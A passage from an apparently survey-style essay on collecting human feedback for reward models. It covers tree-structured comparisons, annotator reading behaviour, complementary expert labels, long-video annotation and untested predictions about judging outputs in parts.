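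The theory represents all possible answers as points in a network. Two answers are linked if they have been compared or if the model already represents them as similar. To estimate how much better one answer is than another, the reward model in effect follows the links between them, and each link adds some uncertainty.

The best way to collect comparisons then depends on how diverse the answers are. Suppose that sorting the answers into M groups reduces the average uncertainty within a group in proportion to M^(−α), for some α between 0 and 1. If the similarity links are noisy, n comparisons from a tree give a smaller uncertainty than comparisons of independently written answers, by a factor of about

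$$\frac{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log n}.$$

With 20,000 comparisons, this factor is about 1.4 for α = 0.5 and about 0.55 for α = 0.9, so the tree would do worse in the second case. These figures ignore constants, which could easily be larger than the effect. If the similarity links have almost no noise, independent answers are better for large n. For less diverse tasks, the two methods have the same growth rate.

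Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on general conversation, grade-school mathematics and dialogue summaries, using about 20,000 comparisons per task. Models trained with the tree data won 74%, 63% and 58% of their contests against models trained with independent answers, an average of 65%. GPT-4 provided the training labels and judged the contests. The experiment did not measure how noisy the similarity links were, so the win rates are evidence that the method works but not that the theory correctly explains why.

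The tree answers contained 21% less text to judge on average, or 9% less if the evaluator also read the shared beginnings. The dialogue summaries did not reduce the amount of text to judge. Qiu and colleagues did not time any human labellers.

They also replaced some of the complete answers with unfinished ones, and the resulting reward models did worse. For short answers that an evaluator can read in full, judging only the first part seems to lose useful information. This does not contradict the case for judging much longer outputs in parts.

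### When a short piece is still hard to judge

Bounded feedback treats length as the only limit on reliable judgement. Several studies suggest that other limits matter too.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked mouse movements to record how people read two answers before choosing one. In about half of the trials, people reread an answer, usually the one they later chose. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, but long reading times were associated with lower agreement, probably because difficult pairs take longer and divide people more. A long reading time is therefore poor evidence that a label is reliable.

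Some short questions need expert judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about the answer, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole safety assessment. The paper argues that splitting a task is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but warns that uncertainty can be correlated across pieces, which makes the judgements hard to combine. If ten judgements each have an independent error of 1 point, their sum is typically off by about 3 points, compared with 10 points if they all share the same error.

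A team can also divide work by expertise instead of length. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses *complementary labels*, which rule out an answer without identifying the right one. A heart specialist might be unable to name a patient's disease but still know that it isn't a heart disease. Suppose each question has four options and the expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If an AI system is right with probability p, experts rule out its answer with probability (1 − p)/3. If they do so 10% of the time, the system's accuracy is about 70%. At that accuracy, an equally precise estimate takes almost four times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones. The method estimates the system's overall accuracy but does not show which individual answers are right.

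Judging very long material in parts requires finding the parts worth judging. In the human evaluation for *PlaylistEval* (2026), annotators chose between two answers to questions about long videos. A language model picked out the relevant moments so that annotators didn't have to watch everything. The annotation took 87 hours in total, and workers' median times ranged from 7 to 11 minutes. But if the model missed a decisive scene, an annotator may have no way of knowing.

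*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people answered questions on unfamiliar subjects with help from a language model. Showing them opposing arguments, or having the model guide their research, gave no overall advantage. Neither study split long outputs into parts, but the results are a reason for caution about Yan and Lipton's suggestion that an AI assistant could tell labellers how well the learner would carry out a plan.

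Readers may also want different things from the same piece. *FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos et al., 2026) presents a system that drafts reports of about 17 sections and decides whether each section needs further research. A round of fact-checking raised the average factuality score from 0.60 to 0.62 but lowered coherence from 4.39 to 4.31 out of 5, so which draft is better depends on the reader's priorities. In a study with 100 participants, preferences differed widely, but the system could learn them. The linear reward models in earlier sections have one set of weights, so pooling labels from such readers would produce an average that may suit few of them.

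### Predictions that people have not yet tested

None of these experiments measures how often splitting a task generally preserves what matters. In the book experiment, only about a fifth of the best model's summaries scored 5 or more. In the website experiment, which used simulated users, the documents met between 55% and 67% of the requirements. Neither figure isolates the effect of splitting, because neither experiment included a comparison with people who could judge the whole task equally well.

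The exponential penalty that Du and colleagues prove for thumbs-up labels on long pieces is also untested. To test it, people would have to judge the same outputs cut into pieces of several lengths, using both thumbs-up labels and numerical totals. Wu and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have used shorter passages, because their reward model had worked better on shorter texts in earlier work. This hints that length matters, but they used comparisons and did not vary length in a controlled way.

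They collected ratings from 1 to 7 alongside the comparisons. A reward model fitted to the ratings was about as accurate as one fitted to the comparisons. This result does not test Yan and Lipton's claim that ratings can reveal the relative worth of different goals, because the program had already fixed the goals and the model never had to choose between them.

There is equally little evidence on how to divide a labelling budget. Wu and colleagues moved from lower to higher levels when the summaries seemed good enough, and did not compare different ways of dividing the same number of labels. In none of these experiments did people judge the same plans under both current-feedback and idealized-feedback, so the size of the bias in Yan and Lipton's bound is unknown for human labellers.
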